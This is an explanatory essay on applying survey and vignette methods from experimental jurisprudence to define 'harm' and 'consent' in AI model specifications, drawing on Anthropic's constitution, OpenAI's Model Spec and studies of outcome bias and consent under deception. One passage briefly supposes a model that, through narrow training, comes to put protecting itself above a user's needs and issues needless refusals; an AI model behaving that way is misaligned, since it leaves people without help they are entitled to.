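# Using Surveys and Vignettes to Define Harm and Consent for AI Specifications

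## What specifications need from the words "harm" and "consent"

A specification is a document in which an AI developer sets out how its model should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its specification a Model Spec. Both companies write in ordinary prose and rely on common words that few people could define, such as "harm" and "consent". Researchers in law and philosophy study what people mean by such words by writing short invented cases, asking members of the public to judge them, and analysing the answers. Whether this method can help someone write a specification depends on what the words are needed for in the specification.

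Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish model specifications, but that little independent guidance exists for writing them. They offer their own guidance and list eight open problems.

### From the document to the model

Much of a specification's use comes during training, when a developer adjusts a model's behaviour by giving it examples and rewarding some answers over others. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. Claude generates training data from the text: material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this data. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents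 the Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour and a target that the company can train toward and evaluate against. It explains that the Spec is not a claim that OpenAI's models already behave that way. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a suite of tests, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, that measures how well models follow the Spec.

A vague word therefore makes individual answers unpredictable and can also affect training and evaluation. If the model that ranks answers applies a narrow meaning of "consent", its successor learns that meaning from the rankings. The people who write the evaluation will then record failures if they use a broader meaning, even though the only disagreement is over what the word means.

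OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both change, and the Spec changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the edition of October 29, 2026, which is current in December 2026. Anthropic's constitution is dated January 21, 2026 and appears still to be in force, since the web page of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* opened with nearly the same preface at the end of November as in January. A survey can take months to design and run, so it should focus on words that last from one edition to the next. "Harm" is one such word, because minimising harm was a general principle of OpenAI's Spec in October 2025 and was one of its five organising values a year later.

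### Eight factors and no definition

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to weigh costs against benefits rather than refuse whatever might do harm, and they count an unhelpful answer as a cost. The harms may be physical, psychological, financial, societal "or other", and may fall on users, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), third parties, non-human beings, society or the world. Eight factors affect how much weight a possible harm deserves.

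| Factor | How the constitution illustrates it |
|---|---|
| Probability of any harm at all | The plausible reasons someone might have for the request |
| Counterfactual impact | The information is freely available anyway |
| Severity, including reversibility | Catastrophe for the world or for Anthropic |
| Breadth | Harm across a society is generally worse than contained harm |
| Whether Claude is the "proximate cause" | Claude did the harm directly, or assisted a human who did it |
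| "Whether consent was given" | A user wants information that could harm only that user |
| Claude's responsibility | Someone deceived Claude into causing the harm |
| Vulnerability of those involved | More care in consumer products than in bare developer access |

The right-hand column gives illustrations, usually one per factor, but no definitions. Askell and colleagues do define some terms. A "liability harm" is a harm that falls on Anthropic because Claude, and not some other agent, performed the action. Deception is an attempt to create false beliefs that people "haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". But these definitions rely on the words "harm" and "consent", which are left undefined.

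"Harm" is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a café owner asks Claude for an advertisement that will draw customers away from the café across the street. If the advertisement works, it causes a financial loss to a third party, but hardly anyone would want Claude to hesitate over writing it. Either the loss is not a harm, or it is a harm that the benefits outweigh, and the list of factors is consistent with both readings. The answer depends largely on which situation one compares the rival's losses with, and philosophers have argued at length over which comparison to use.

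In law, a "proximate cause" is a cause close enough to an injury for a court to hold someone liable. Some courts have judged closeness by whether the injury was foreseeable, and others by how directly it followed. The constitution's test is whether the harm occurs through another person's free act. Askell and colleagues compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks into a house. They judge the first more culpable, though both may have done wrong. The comparison is clear enough for an assistant that only gives information. It helps less when a user instructs Claude to run a program that wipes a stranger's files, because the user chose the act and Claude performed it.

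Consent poses a different problem, because the illustration seems to settle more than it does. Suppose a man asks Claude for a plan for a ten-day water fast. He is an adult, the danger falls on him, and he asks explicitly, so his case resembles the one in the list. But he believes the fast will cure his diabetes, because a supplement seller told him so. Lawyers and philosophers mostly hold that consent is valid only if a person gives it knowingly, competently and freely. On this canonical view, his false belief may void his consent. Experiments on consent under deception suggest that many ordinary speakers would still say he consented. The list of factors treats deception as relevant when Claude is deceived, since Claude is then less responsible, but it leaves open what follows when the user is deceived.

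The gap may matter little in this case. Whatever "consent" means, Claude ought to tell the man that the fast is no cure, and the severity of the danger counts against giving him the plan. But Askell and colleagues put consent on the list because it should sometimes change the decision, and in those cases Claude's answer depends on how it interprets the word.

Anthropic deliberately leaves such words undefined. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation and because training on a narrow rule can have wide effects. For example, a model might learn always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that does the person no good. This habit may generalise, so that the model comes to put protecting itself above the person's needs. A rigid definition of consent could misfire in a similar way, by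 teaching a model to question every adult who asks about a risky hobby. They also expect Claude to use human concepts by default, since it learned from human text. This is a reasonable defence of leaving the words undefined, but it rests on the empirical assumptions that people share a concept of consent and that Claude has learned it. Anthropic must also want that concept, rather than the stricter legal one, to guide the model.

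### Harm and agreement in the Model Spec

OpenAI deals with "harm" more by naming the worst cases and setting rules for them. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) drew red lines around "critical and high severity harms", ranging from genocide, torture and human trafficking to weapons of mass destruction, child abuse and mass surveillance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the current edition with an earlier one and found the same red lines but different categories of risk. The earlier edition listed misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions, while the current one lists manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Both lists classify the sources of harm without defining it.

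The new edition does explain the value of minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as a duty to stay within fixed safety limits and to consider what a model's actions are likely to lead to. The limits cover the gravest cases. In all other cases, the model has to foresee the consequences and decide which are harmful and which are merely unwelcome, as in the example of the two cafés.

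The parts of the 2025 edition that set out goals, red lines and levels of authority do not use the word "consent". They rely on agreement and permission instead. OpenAI ranks every instruction by authority and lets users override some of the defaults. Certain defaults require an explicit instruction, while context is enough to override others, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing. This resembles the legal distinction between express and implied consent. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle for models that act on a user's behalf. It compares the model to a consultant working under a contract, and lets the model act only where the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the actions, subgoals and costs.

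A passage in the October 2026 edition, which Mowshowitz quotes, discusses consent that a person hasn't given but probably would. The model may consider how a user would respond to information they have overlooked, and may raise that information with them. But predicting that the user would eventually make some choice does not entitle the model to act as if they had made it. Anthropic's definition of deception treats hypothetical agreement differently, because it does not count a false belief as deception if the person would have agreed to it. The two provisions cover different situations and need not conflict. Even so, anyone who uses "consent" in a specification has to decide whether "would agree" ever counts as "agrees", and ordinary usage may or may not help.

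Mowshowitz also contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. This difference matters when a word is unclear. If a rule depends on the word, misreading it produces a violation or a needless refusal, whereas if the word names one of eight factors to be weighed, the other seven may correct the error. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The same criticism applies to the constitution's illustration of consent, in which the user sounds informed and risks only himself.

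### Experimental jurisprudence

If the documents illustrate only the clear cases of a concept, one way to find where it stops applying is to ask the people who use it. Experimental jurisprudence is the empirical study of legal and philosophical concepts, mostly through survey experiments. It grew out of experimental philosophy, a movement that took shape in the early 2000s, when some philosophers began to run surveys on questions that their colleagues answered from their own intuitions.

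One of the movement's best-known early experiments concerns harm. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a vignette, a short invented case that a participant reads and then judges. The chairman of a company approves a new programme to make money, knowing that it will also harm the environment and not caring about that at all. Most participants (82 per cent) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 per cent said that the chairman helped the environment intentionally. The chairman's knowledge and indifference are the same in both versions. Few philosophers would have predicted by reflection alone that the goodness or badness of a side effect could change whether people call it intentional.

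Lawyers also had reason to take an interest, since statutes and judgments use many everyday words, such as "cause", "intent" and "reasonable", and courts often assume that these words keep something like their everyday sense. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that judges follow common-sense notions when they talk about causes. They supported this claim with cases and careful attention to language, but ran no surveys. Paul Robinson and John Darley surveyed the public about criminal liability in the 1990s. Over the following decades, experimental philosophy gave such work a more precise method, which uses pairs of vignettes that differ in a single feature.

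Work in the field has three aims. The most constructive is to analyse a concept. If changing one feature of a case changes people's verdict, that feature is probably among their grounds for applying the word. The second aim is to challenge philosophers who write "we would say" without having asked anyone else. The third is to explain how people reach their judgements, including the biases that cause mistakes.

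All of this is useful for writing specifications. A small group of staff at one company who write "whether consent was given" may be wrong about what other people mean by consent, just as a philosopher who writes "we would say" may be wrong about what other people would say. Conceptual analysis could supply the difficult examples that the documents lack. Without some account of how people make judgments, nobody can tell whether their answers reflect the concept or a lapse of attention. Developers already seek the public's views, and OpenAI has revised its Spec partly on public input, but asking people what a model should do is different from finding out what they mean by a word.

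### What would count as knowing the concept well enough

Writing a specification requires understanding the ordinary concept of consent well enough to support a line of text, but it does not require a complete theory of consent. Five tests help define "well enough".

*Repeatability* means that a question gets similar answers when researchers ask it again, both with a new sample and with the same people some weeks later. If 70 of 100 participants say in March that the fasting man consented, and 45 of 100 say so in June, neither figure is reliable enough to write into an instruction.

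*Validity* means that the answers reflect the concept and not the wording of the question or the outcome of the story. If the man ends up in hospital, some participants will want to blame the seller or the chatbot. If the questionnaire asks only about consent, they may express that blame by denying that he consented. If they did so consistently in every sample, the result would be repeatable but would measure blame rather than consent.

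*Agreement* means that enough people share the concept. An average can hide disagreement, because a midpoint rating may come from a public that finds the case hard or from two camps that each find it obvious. A specification's author can tell a model to treat a hard case as borderline, but if the public is split, the author must decide whose usage to follow or choose a different word. Statistics can't determine how many people are enough, because that depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong reading would be and for whom.

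*Transfer* means that the concept applies to the cases an AI handles. Consent in law and philosophy usually concerns people who can see each other, such as a surgeon and a patient or a police officer and a driver. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude typically cannot verify whom it is speaking with, and it also talks with a very large number of people at once. Participants may have a firm opinion about a friend who shares a fasting plan but no settled opinion about a system that gives the same plan to thousands of strangers, a few of whom are ill.

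*Justification* means that there is reason to follow the concept once it is known. Many people can share a mistaken concept, and more surveys would only describe the mistake more precisely. Anthropic already departs from ordinary standards on white lies. Askell and colleagues note that many people think it is fine to say they love a gift they dislike, but they forbid Claude to tell even white lies like this, because people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them and because small lies from a system that talks to so many people could badly damage that trust. A survey on white lies could pass the other four tests and still give no reason to change that instruction. Anyone who wants a specification to use the ordinary concept of consent needs to justify that choice in a similar way. They could argue that people can better predict a model that uses words as they do, or that a private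 company has no obvious standing to redefine those words for them.

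## How a vignette experiment leads from answers to a concept

We have to find out what the ordinary concept of consent is before we can argue for following it. Philosophers have usually studied such concepts alone, by proposing a definition and then inventing a possible counterexample. Tobia's *Experimental Jurisprudence* gives an example about "reasonable care", the standard that courts use to decide who was negligent. The proposed definition is that care is reasonable if and only if it maximises expected welfare. In the test case, a yacht company gives all its profits to a very effective charity. Each yacht it sells saves five lives, but the pollution from building it kills one person in the nearby town. A cheap new process would end the pollution but reduce the donation, so that each yacht saved only two lives. The company keeps the old process. It has maximised welfare, with a net gain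 of four lives per yacht instead of two, yet it doesn't seem to have taken reasonable care. If other people agree, the definition needs revising.

Tobia presents the survey experiment as an empirical version of the same procedure, in which researchers put the case to a sample of people and count their answers.

### Two versions of one story

In the earlier example, a man wants a plan for a ten-day water fast because a supplement seller told him that it would cure his diabetes. A researcher who suspects that the lie affects his consent writes two versions of the story. In one, the seller lies. In the other, the seller truthfully tells him that the fast will do nothing for his diabetes, and he wants to fast anyway. The versions are otherwise identical. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one version, and everyone answers the same question, such as how far the man consented to the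 risks of the fast. If the group that read about the lie gives lower ratings on average, the researcher infers that people's concept of consent is sensitive to deception.

Random assignment gives the two groups roughly the same mix of ages, temperaments and opinions about dieting, so a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the difference between the texts. Both groups also answer the same question. If its wording leads people to give generous ratings, it will tend to raise both averages, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the distortion.

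Inferring the concept from the answers is less secure, because changing one feature of the vignette may change several in the reader's mind. In the truthful version the man has no obvious reason to fast, and some readers may suspect that he isn't thinking clearly. They would then give lower ratings for a reason unrelated to the lie. A careful researcher would give him another motive, such as a religious vow, in both versions.

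People can possess a concept without being able to spell out what follows from it, as Lewis points out in *Competing Conceptual Inferences and the Limits of Experimental Jurisprudence*. If a pollster asks them outright whether a person can consent after being lied to, their answers record what they believe about their own concept, and they may be wrong about it. They reveal more by applying the concept to cases that a researcher varies in a controlled way. When each participant reads only one version, nobody needs to notice which feature matters or know that another version exists. Comparing answers across versions can therefore detect influences that participants don't recognise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) explains. The effect in Knobe's story of the chairman is a likely example.

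### What a difference between two averages shows

In an invented example, 100 participants read the truthful version and another 100 read the version with the lie. Each rates the man's consent from 0 (no consent) to 100 (full consent). The mean rating is 80 in the first group and 60 in the second. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the mean, is 30 in both groups.

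The difference is 20 points. Another 200 people would produce a slightly different figure, and the standard error estimates how much it would typically vary from sample to sample:

√(30²/100 + 30²/100) = √18 ≈ 4.2

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 12 to about 28. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of them would contain the true difference. If the lie had no effect, a gap of 20 points or more would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 studies. The researcher can conclude that the lie, or something that came with it in the text, lowered the ratings.

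Both means are above 50, but the middle of the scale is not the boundary of the concept, so the researcher cannot conclude that people think the deceived man still consented, only less fully. One participant may use 60 to mean "yes, with reservations" and another to mean "not really". To look for a boundary, the researcher would do better to ask for a yes or a no about a series of stories in which the lie becomes more serious. The answers would show where the majority changes from yes to no, though that point describes the population as a whole and few individuals may draw the line there.

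The mean of 60 also does not show whether the group was split. If half the group answered 90 and the other half 30, the mean would be 60 and the standard deviation 30. Answers scattered over most of the scale could give the same mean and standard deviation, so the researcher should publish the whole distribution.

Finally, the standard error accounts for variation between people but not between stories. With 20,000 participants the confidence interval would be very narrow, but it would still apply only to one story about one man, one fast and one lie. Researchers would need to test more stories to learn whether the result holds for lies in general.

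### Weighing several features at once

Researchers often vary several features in one experiment. In a factorial design, they test every combination of the features' different versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida, who studied when people think someone has broken a rule. Suppose a rule forbids vehicles in a park to keep visitors safe. A driver who speeds through the park violates both the rule's text and its purpose. Someone who mounts a working truck on a pedestal as a monument violates only the text, someone who walks about swinging a chainsaw violates only the purpose, and someone who strolls through the park violates neither. Participants saw a violation most often in cases like the speeding driver, followed by cases like the truck and then the chainsaw, and seldom in cases like the stroll. Both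 text and purpose therefore affected their judgments, and text had the larger effect.

Adding a second feature to the invented story of the fast can show how such a design yields a weight for each feature. In half the versions, the man's brother presses him to go through with it. Four groups of 100 people each read one of the four combinations, and we assume the standard deviation in each group is still 30.

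| | No pressure | Pressure from the brother |
|---|---|---|
| Seller tells the truth | 80 | 50 |
| Seller lies | 60 | 45 |

A single formula reproduces the four means, where L is 1 if the seller lies and P is 1 if the brother presses him, and each is otherwise 0:

rating = 80 − 20L − 30P + 15LP

The lie lowers the rating by 20 points when nobody presses the man and by 5 when his brother does. Its average weight is 12.5 points, and the average weight of pressure is 22.5. The last term in the formula is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the other. Here it would suggest that a lie can do little more to weaken the man's consent once he is under pressure. Without the interaction, the fourth mean would have been 30.

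All 400 participants contribute to each average weight, so its standard error is 3 points, compared with 6 for the interaction. A study can therefore be large enough to estimate the weights but too small to show whether the factors interact.

The same approach extends to longer lists. Combining two versions of each of the eight factors in Anthropic's constitution would make 256 stories, but each participant could rate just a dozen chosen at random. The researcher could then estimate each factor's weight by regression, which finds the formula that best fits the ratings. But the weights would depend on the versions the researcher wrote. "Pressure" will get a greater weight if the brother threatens to throw the man out of the house than if he nags. The weights are also averages, so they can hide a split among participants, just as a mean rating can.

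### The flood study

A feature can change people's answers without being part of their concept. Tobia illustrates the problem with an experiment by Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde, who gave professional judges a story much like Knobe's. A mayor approves a new highway, knowing it will harm the environment and not caring. In one version the construction will disturb some animals, and in the other it will kill them. Judges who read that the animals would die agreed more strongly that the mayor harmed the environment intentionally. The concept of intention may be sensitive to the severity of the harm, or severe harm may bias people's judgments about intention even though it is irrelevant by their own standards. The comparison of the two groups is consistent with both explanations.

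In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tried to separate these explanations in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. Their main story concerns Ms. Russel, who owns a strawberry farm and houses her workers near a river. Two years ago, an unexpected flood damaged the lodgings. She has taken precautions since then, but there has not been another flood. This year she believes there will be no flood, so she leaves the temporary barriers in storage and spends part of the money on the workers' kitchens. In the neutral ending, the river stays low. In the bad ending, a downpour that nobody foresaw floods the lodgings, injures several workers and kills one worker and his two children.

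In the first experiment, 169 people in the United States each read one ending, so the researchers compared different people (a between-subjects design). Participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely a flood had been "from an objective point of view". Kneer and Skoczeń measured subjective probability, the likelihood from Ms. Russel's own position, by asking whether she had good reasons to believe that there would be no flood. They also asked whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been (negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved.

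In the second experiment, another 84 people read both endings side by side, with one of the farmers renamed Ms. Miller. This is a within-subjects design, in which each participant judges all the versions. The table gives the size of some effects as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. In the invented example of the fast, the lie's effect is a *d* of 20/30, or about 0.67. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

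| Judgment | Effect of the flood when each person read one ending (*d*) | Result when each person read both endings |
|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.66 | No significant difference; 79% rated both farms within 5 points |
| Subjective probability | 0.78 | Small and barely significant; 80% rated both farms within 5 points |
| Recklessness | 0.33 | Small but significant; about 80% gave identical ratings |
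| Negligence | 0.61 | Small but significant; about 80% gave identical ratings |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.49; a majority gave identical ratings |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.63; 49% gave identical ratings |

The five-point margin is needed because participants marked probabilities on a slider, which is hard to set to the same number twice. Without the margin, the share of identical ratings for objective probability was not significantly above half.

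A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another do not by themselves show that the effects differ, particularly when the second experiment has only 84 participants. Kneer and Skoczeń therefore compared the designs directly, pooling the flood data with data from a second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection to test his car. The outcome had a significantly smaller effect on both kinds of probability judgment, and on negligence, blame and punishment, when participants saw the two endings together. The reduction for recklessness was not significant.

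They conclude that the ordinary concept of probability does not depend on the outcome, and that the people who read only the bad ending made a performance error, an answer that departs from a person's own concept. They attribute the error to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. A statistical analysis suggested that participants who read about the flood thought Ms. Russel had had weaker grounds for confidence, so they judged her more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. Most of the flood's effect on punishment, however, was direct, and about half the participants still gave the two farmers different punishment ratings when they compared them. Kneer and Skoczeń infer that outcomes do belong to the ordinary concept of deserved punishment, although people who read only one ending may give them too much weight.

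Two further experiments support the idea that readers of a single ending were misjudging the odds. In one, some participants read both possible endings before learning which had occurred, and the outcome no longer significantly affected their probability ratings. In the other, an expert witness said the chance of a flood had been 5%. The outcome's effect on ratings of objective probability fell to a *d* of 0.10, though more than half the participants still put the chance above 5%.

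### Which design shows the concept?

The argument for trusting the side-by-side comparison is that participants can see exactly what differs between the cases. Participants who thought that a flood made the earlier risk greater could have rated the farms differently, but most rated them the same. Kneer used the same reasoning in *No luck for moral luck*, an earlier paper with Edouard Machery on moral luck, the question of whether people deserve more blame when their actions happen to turn out badly. They found that several moral judgments differed with the outcome when people read one case, but that the difference was limited when people compared two.

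But a participant who sees both versions may also guess what the researchers are testing and give matching answers to look consistent. Conversely, Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang showed in 2004 that people comparing two options side by side tend to exaggerate differences that would matter little to them if they saw either option alone. Kneer and Skoczeń concede that some biases may be "sticky" enough to survive the comparison. When an effect disappears under comparison, they claim only "preliminary grounds for a bias".

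The participants may also not have made an error. Nobes (2023) considers whether outcome effects come from hindsight bias or from a more rational updating of judgments. If someone is unsure how often a river floods, news of a flood is evidence that the risk was higher than it seemed. The within-subjects result does not rule out this explanation, because a reader who sees two farms with identical descriptions, one flooded and one dry, should use both outcomes to judge each farm, and so should rate them alike. The updating account fits the question about Ms. Russel's reasons less well, because nobody in the story foresaw the downpour. On either account, the outcome is a source of error or evidence about something else, not part of the concept of probability.

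These designs give a less clear answer about blame. Most participants in the flood study blamed the two farmers equally, but enough disagreed to produce a medium-sized difference in the means. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* also reports a clear effect of luck in a within-subjects experiment when it combines ratings of wrongness, blame and punishment. The minority who blame the unlucky person more may have a persistent bias or a different concept of blame. Comparing averages can't distinguish between these possibilities, so a researcher would need to ask those participants for their reasons or test whether they keep their answers after reflection.

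The best approach is to run both designs and compare the results. If a feature changes the answers in both, it probably belongs to the concept. If it changes them only when each person reads a single version, a specification writer has good reason to leave it out. Suppose participants are less likely to say the fasting man consented when the story ends with him in hospital, but the difference disappears when they compare the two endings. A specification should not then make his consent depend on how the fast turned out, and a model has to respond before the outcome is known anyway. The between-subjects result would still help predict complaints, since the public usually hears about a chatbot's advice after something has gone wrong, and hears only one ending.

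### Can answers to short questions reveal a concept?

The legal philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that participants may not see what their answers commit them to. Flanagan (2023) reports in *The burning armchair* that Himma thinks a poll reveals little unless its questions make clear every implication that might change a participant's answer. Himma criticises a survey about a thought experiment by Joseph Raz. Raz imagined a society of angels with rules and public institutions but no punishments, because no angel ever wants to disobey, and claimed that everyone would recognise it as having a legal system. When Lucas Miotto, Guilherme Almeida and Noel Struchiner put the case to laypeople, 59% agreed that the angels have a legal system and 35% disagreed. Himma objects that morally perfect beings would need no criminal law, so anyone who says the angels have a legal system must accept that a legal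 system need not prohibit harmful acts. The participants might have answered differently if someone had told them this.

Flanagan replies that such explanations would defeat the purpose of the survey. Participants would infer which answers the theorists considered mistaken, and the results would show how people respond after being taught some legal theory. The requirement would also rule out much of experimental psychology, which relies on simple stories without theoretical commentary. Flanagan adds that a later experiment by the same researchers replaced the angels with ordinary humans and confirmed the original result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no story could spell out every relevant implication, so a strict version of Himma's demand would rule out all surveys about concepts. A milder version only asks researchers to think harder about which implications to include.

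The milder version matters for specifications. A participant who says that the fasting man consented may not realise that, under Anthropic's list of factors, his consent could count in favour of giving him the plan. Explaining this does not amount to teaching a theory, because it is a plain fact about how a company would use the answer. But the explanation may lead participants to answer whether he should get the plan instead of whether he consented. The researcher can vary the explanation like any other feature, giving it to a random half of the participants. If both halves give similar answers, the implication makes no difference, but if they don't, the author should be cautious about carrying the simple answer over into a specification.

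Julie Dickson, another legal philosopher, raises a different doubt in *Elucidating Law* (2022). Dickson argues that people's understanding of law is largely implicit and shows in many attitudes and habits, which philosophers have to interpret. They cannot simply collect opinions, so Dickson considers survey results "at best" a starting point. Part of the reply is that participants in an experiment apply a concept to a case and are not asked to describe their understanding of it. The researcher works out from the pattern of answers which features of the case influenced them. Lewis thinks controlled changes to a case can bring out this kind of implicit knowledge.

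Defenders of experiments mostly accept the rest of Dickson's point. Tobia (2023), in *Methodology and innovation in jurisprudence*, a review of Dickson's book, proposes experiments as a complement to philosophical work on method. People still have to interpret the results, as the dispute over the flood study shows, and choose what to vary. The researcher in the fasting example tested a lie because lawyers and philosophers had long argued about lies. If ordinary people also care whether the man slept on his decision, the experiment will not reveal it unless someone thinks to put that in the story.

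## How people judge consent given under deception, pressure or incapacity

Consent changes what other people may do to us, which is why lawyers and philosophers have argued about lies told to obtain it. In the legal theorist Heidi Hurd's examples, consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a handshake. On the standard view, it has this power because it expresses a person's own will. Valid consent requires knowledge, which fraud removes; competence, which incapacity removes; and freedom, which coercion removes. The bioethicists DeGrazia and Millum likewise base a doctor's duty to obtain consent on respect for the patient's autonomy.

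The philosopher Joel Feinberg illustrated the case against deception with the example of someone who sprinkles arsenic on their scrambled eggs, thinking it is salt. They move their hand deliberately, but they haven't chosen to eat poison. A patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about its risks is in much the same position.

Philosophers disagree about how far this argument goes. Tom Dougherty argued in 2013 that a lie voids consent to sex whenever it hides a deal-breaker, a fact that would have made the person refuse, even one as minor as natural hair colour. He reasons that we waive only the rights we intend to waive, and we don't intend to permit anything we would object to. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, agree with Dougherty about lies but reject his explanation. They discuss his example of Courtney, who lets Candace store antique skis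 in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty's explanation implies that Courtney never consented, although nobody lied to her. Dougherty accepts this and says that Candace's ignorance excuses her.

Bromwich and Millum reply that ignorance is a poor excuse when a deal-breaker is likely. Two near strangers after a first date can be fairly sure that some fact about one of them would put the other off, so the account Bromwich and Millum criticize would require the pair to question each other for an hour before having sex. It would also void the consent of someone who knew all the facts but later regretted how the experience felt. Bromwich and Millum instead separate what the person asking for consent must disclose from what the person giving it must understand. They argue that a lie voids consent because the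 liar uses the disclosure to control the other person's decision.

The distinction matters for the man who wants a plan for a ten-day fast. The supplement seller lied to him, but Claude didn't. If Claude also tells him the truth about fasting and diabetes, it has disclosed what it should, and whether his consent is valid seems to depend on how much consent requires him to understand.

Theorists agree more about direct lies. Outside sexual contexts, hardly any theorist doubts that consent is void when the person seeking it knowingly lies about a deal-breaker, though many people excuse small lies told to get sex.

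### Lies about deal-breakers

In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers surveyed American adults online about lies told to get someone's consent. In each vignette, one person knows the other's deal-breaker and lies outright about it to get them to agree. The vignettes don't cover exaggeration, silence or honest mistakes.

In the best-known story, Ellen meets Frank at a night class and makes clear that she won't sleep with married men. Frank is married but says he isn't, and Ellen agrees to sleep with him. One hundred participants rated whether she consented on a slider from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The mean was 77. While 32% chose 100, only four people chose 0, the answer many consent theorists would give. Participants still judged Frank harshly, rating his behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness and his likeability 13. In a separate study, Sommers varied which character lied,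 and the ratings did not differ significantly.

Sommers found the same pattern in stories that had nothing to do with sex.

| Who lies, and about what | Participants | Mean consent (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Police say they are looking for drugs, but they want to find guns | 58 | 82 |
| A man says he is unmarried | 100 | 77 |
| A seller says a house has no termites | 48 | 73 |
| A scientist says a brain scan will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 51 | 73 |
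| A surgeon says insurance will pay for an ankle operation | 97 | 67 |
| A man says he doesn't have HIV, and doesn't transmit it | 48 | 54 |
| A man says he doesn't have HIV, and transmits it | 52 | 49 |

The means for other lies told to a sexual partner ranged from 62, for a hidden criminal record, to 90, for a man who hid that he was bisexual.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the ankle result differently, as 66% of participants affirming that the patient consented. In Sommers's article, participants answered with a slider rather than yes or no, and 66% put it above the midpoint. The percentage therefore treats 50 as the boundary of consent. The mean rating is a separate figure, 66.60, and both are correct.

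Participants also disagreed more than the averages suggest. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can reach at most about 50, when half the participants choose 0 and half choose 100. It was 42 when the man transmitted HIV, so the mean of 49 reflects opposed views more than a shared sense that the case was hard. On a separate yes-or-no question, 60% said the man had not raped his partner. One participant called his conduct attempted murder or assault but thought the sex itself was consensual. Ratings of the ankle operation were nearly as divided, with a standard deviation of 40, compared with 27 for Ellen's case. Agreement, one of the five tests, is therefore stronger for some lies than for others.

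The evidence for validity is stronger. Participants disliked Frank so much that they would have rated his conduct less consensual if they had used the question about consent to express blame. Their ratings also varied little with the outcome of the story. Consent to the ankle operation averaged 71 when the patient developed an infection and 68 when he didn't, and the two HIV stories differed by only four points. Groups of about 50 people are too small to rule out an effect of about ten points, but the observed differences are far smaller than the effect that a flood had on judgments of probability. In another pair of stories, a dishonest police search turned up either child pornography or an illegal recording of a musical. Participants thought far worse of the man with the pornography but rated his consent similarly.

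Sommers repeated five of the stories with a nationally representative sample of 252 people, and in each one, most people again saw consent. No demographic group differed consistently from the others. Older people saw more consent in six comparisons and more educated people saw less in five, but Sommers ran so many tests that some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Saying yes and consenting

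Sommers's participants may have taken the question too literally and reported only that Ellen said yes. Peter Westen, a legal theorist, distinguishes factual consent, in which a person merely acquiesces, from legal consent, which makes the act lawful. A woman who submits at gunpoint gives factual consent but not legal consent. In 1992 a Texas grand jury declined to indict a man who had attacked a woman at knifepoint, apparently because she had agreed to submit if he wore a condom. Westen suspects that the jurors confused the two meanings, and Sommers's participants may have done the same.

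Sommers's second study tested whether people think an act is less wrong when someone lies to get a yes. In the story, Emily refuses to have sex with her boyfriend John until he has taken a test for the Zika virus. The couple often wake each other by starting sex, which let Sommers write the story without violence. In one version, John admits that he hasn't taken the test and Emily says no. In the other, he lies and she says yes. He has sex with her in both versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 101 participants rated the sex as more consensual after the lie (4.8) than after the refusal (2.6). After the lie, they also agreed less strongly that John should be punished (3.5 against 4.9) and that he had raped Emily (2.2 against 4.5).

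In a second pair of stories, the victim is under anaesthetic, so participants had no reason to suspect that she fought back. Sophia is about to have surgery on one leg, and her surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her other foot during the same operation. She wants this only if her insurance will pay. In one version the surgeon admits that it won't, and she refuses. In the other he lies and says it will, and she agrees. He fixes the bunion in both. On average, participants rated her consent at 8 out of 100 after the refusal and 42 after the lie. They also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment when he had lied to get her agreement (5.0 out of 7) than when he had operated despite her refusal (6.2).

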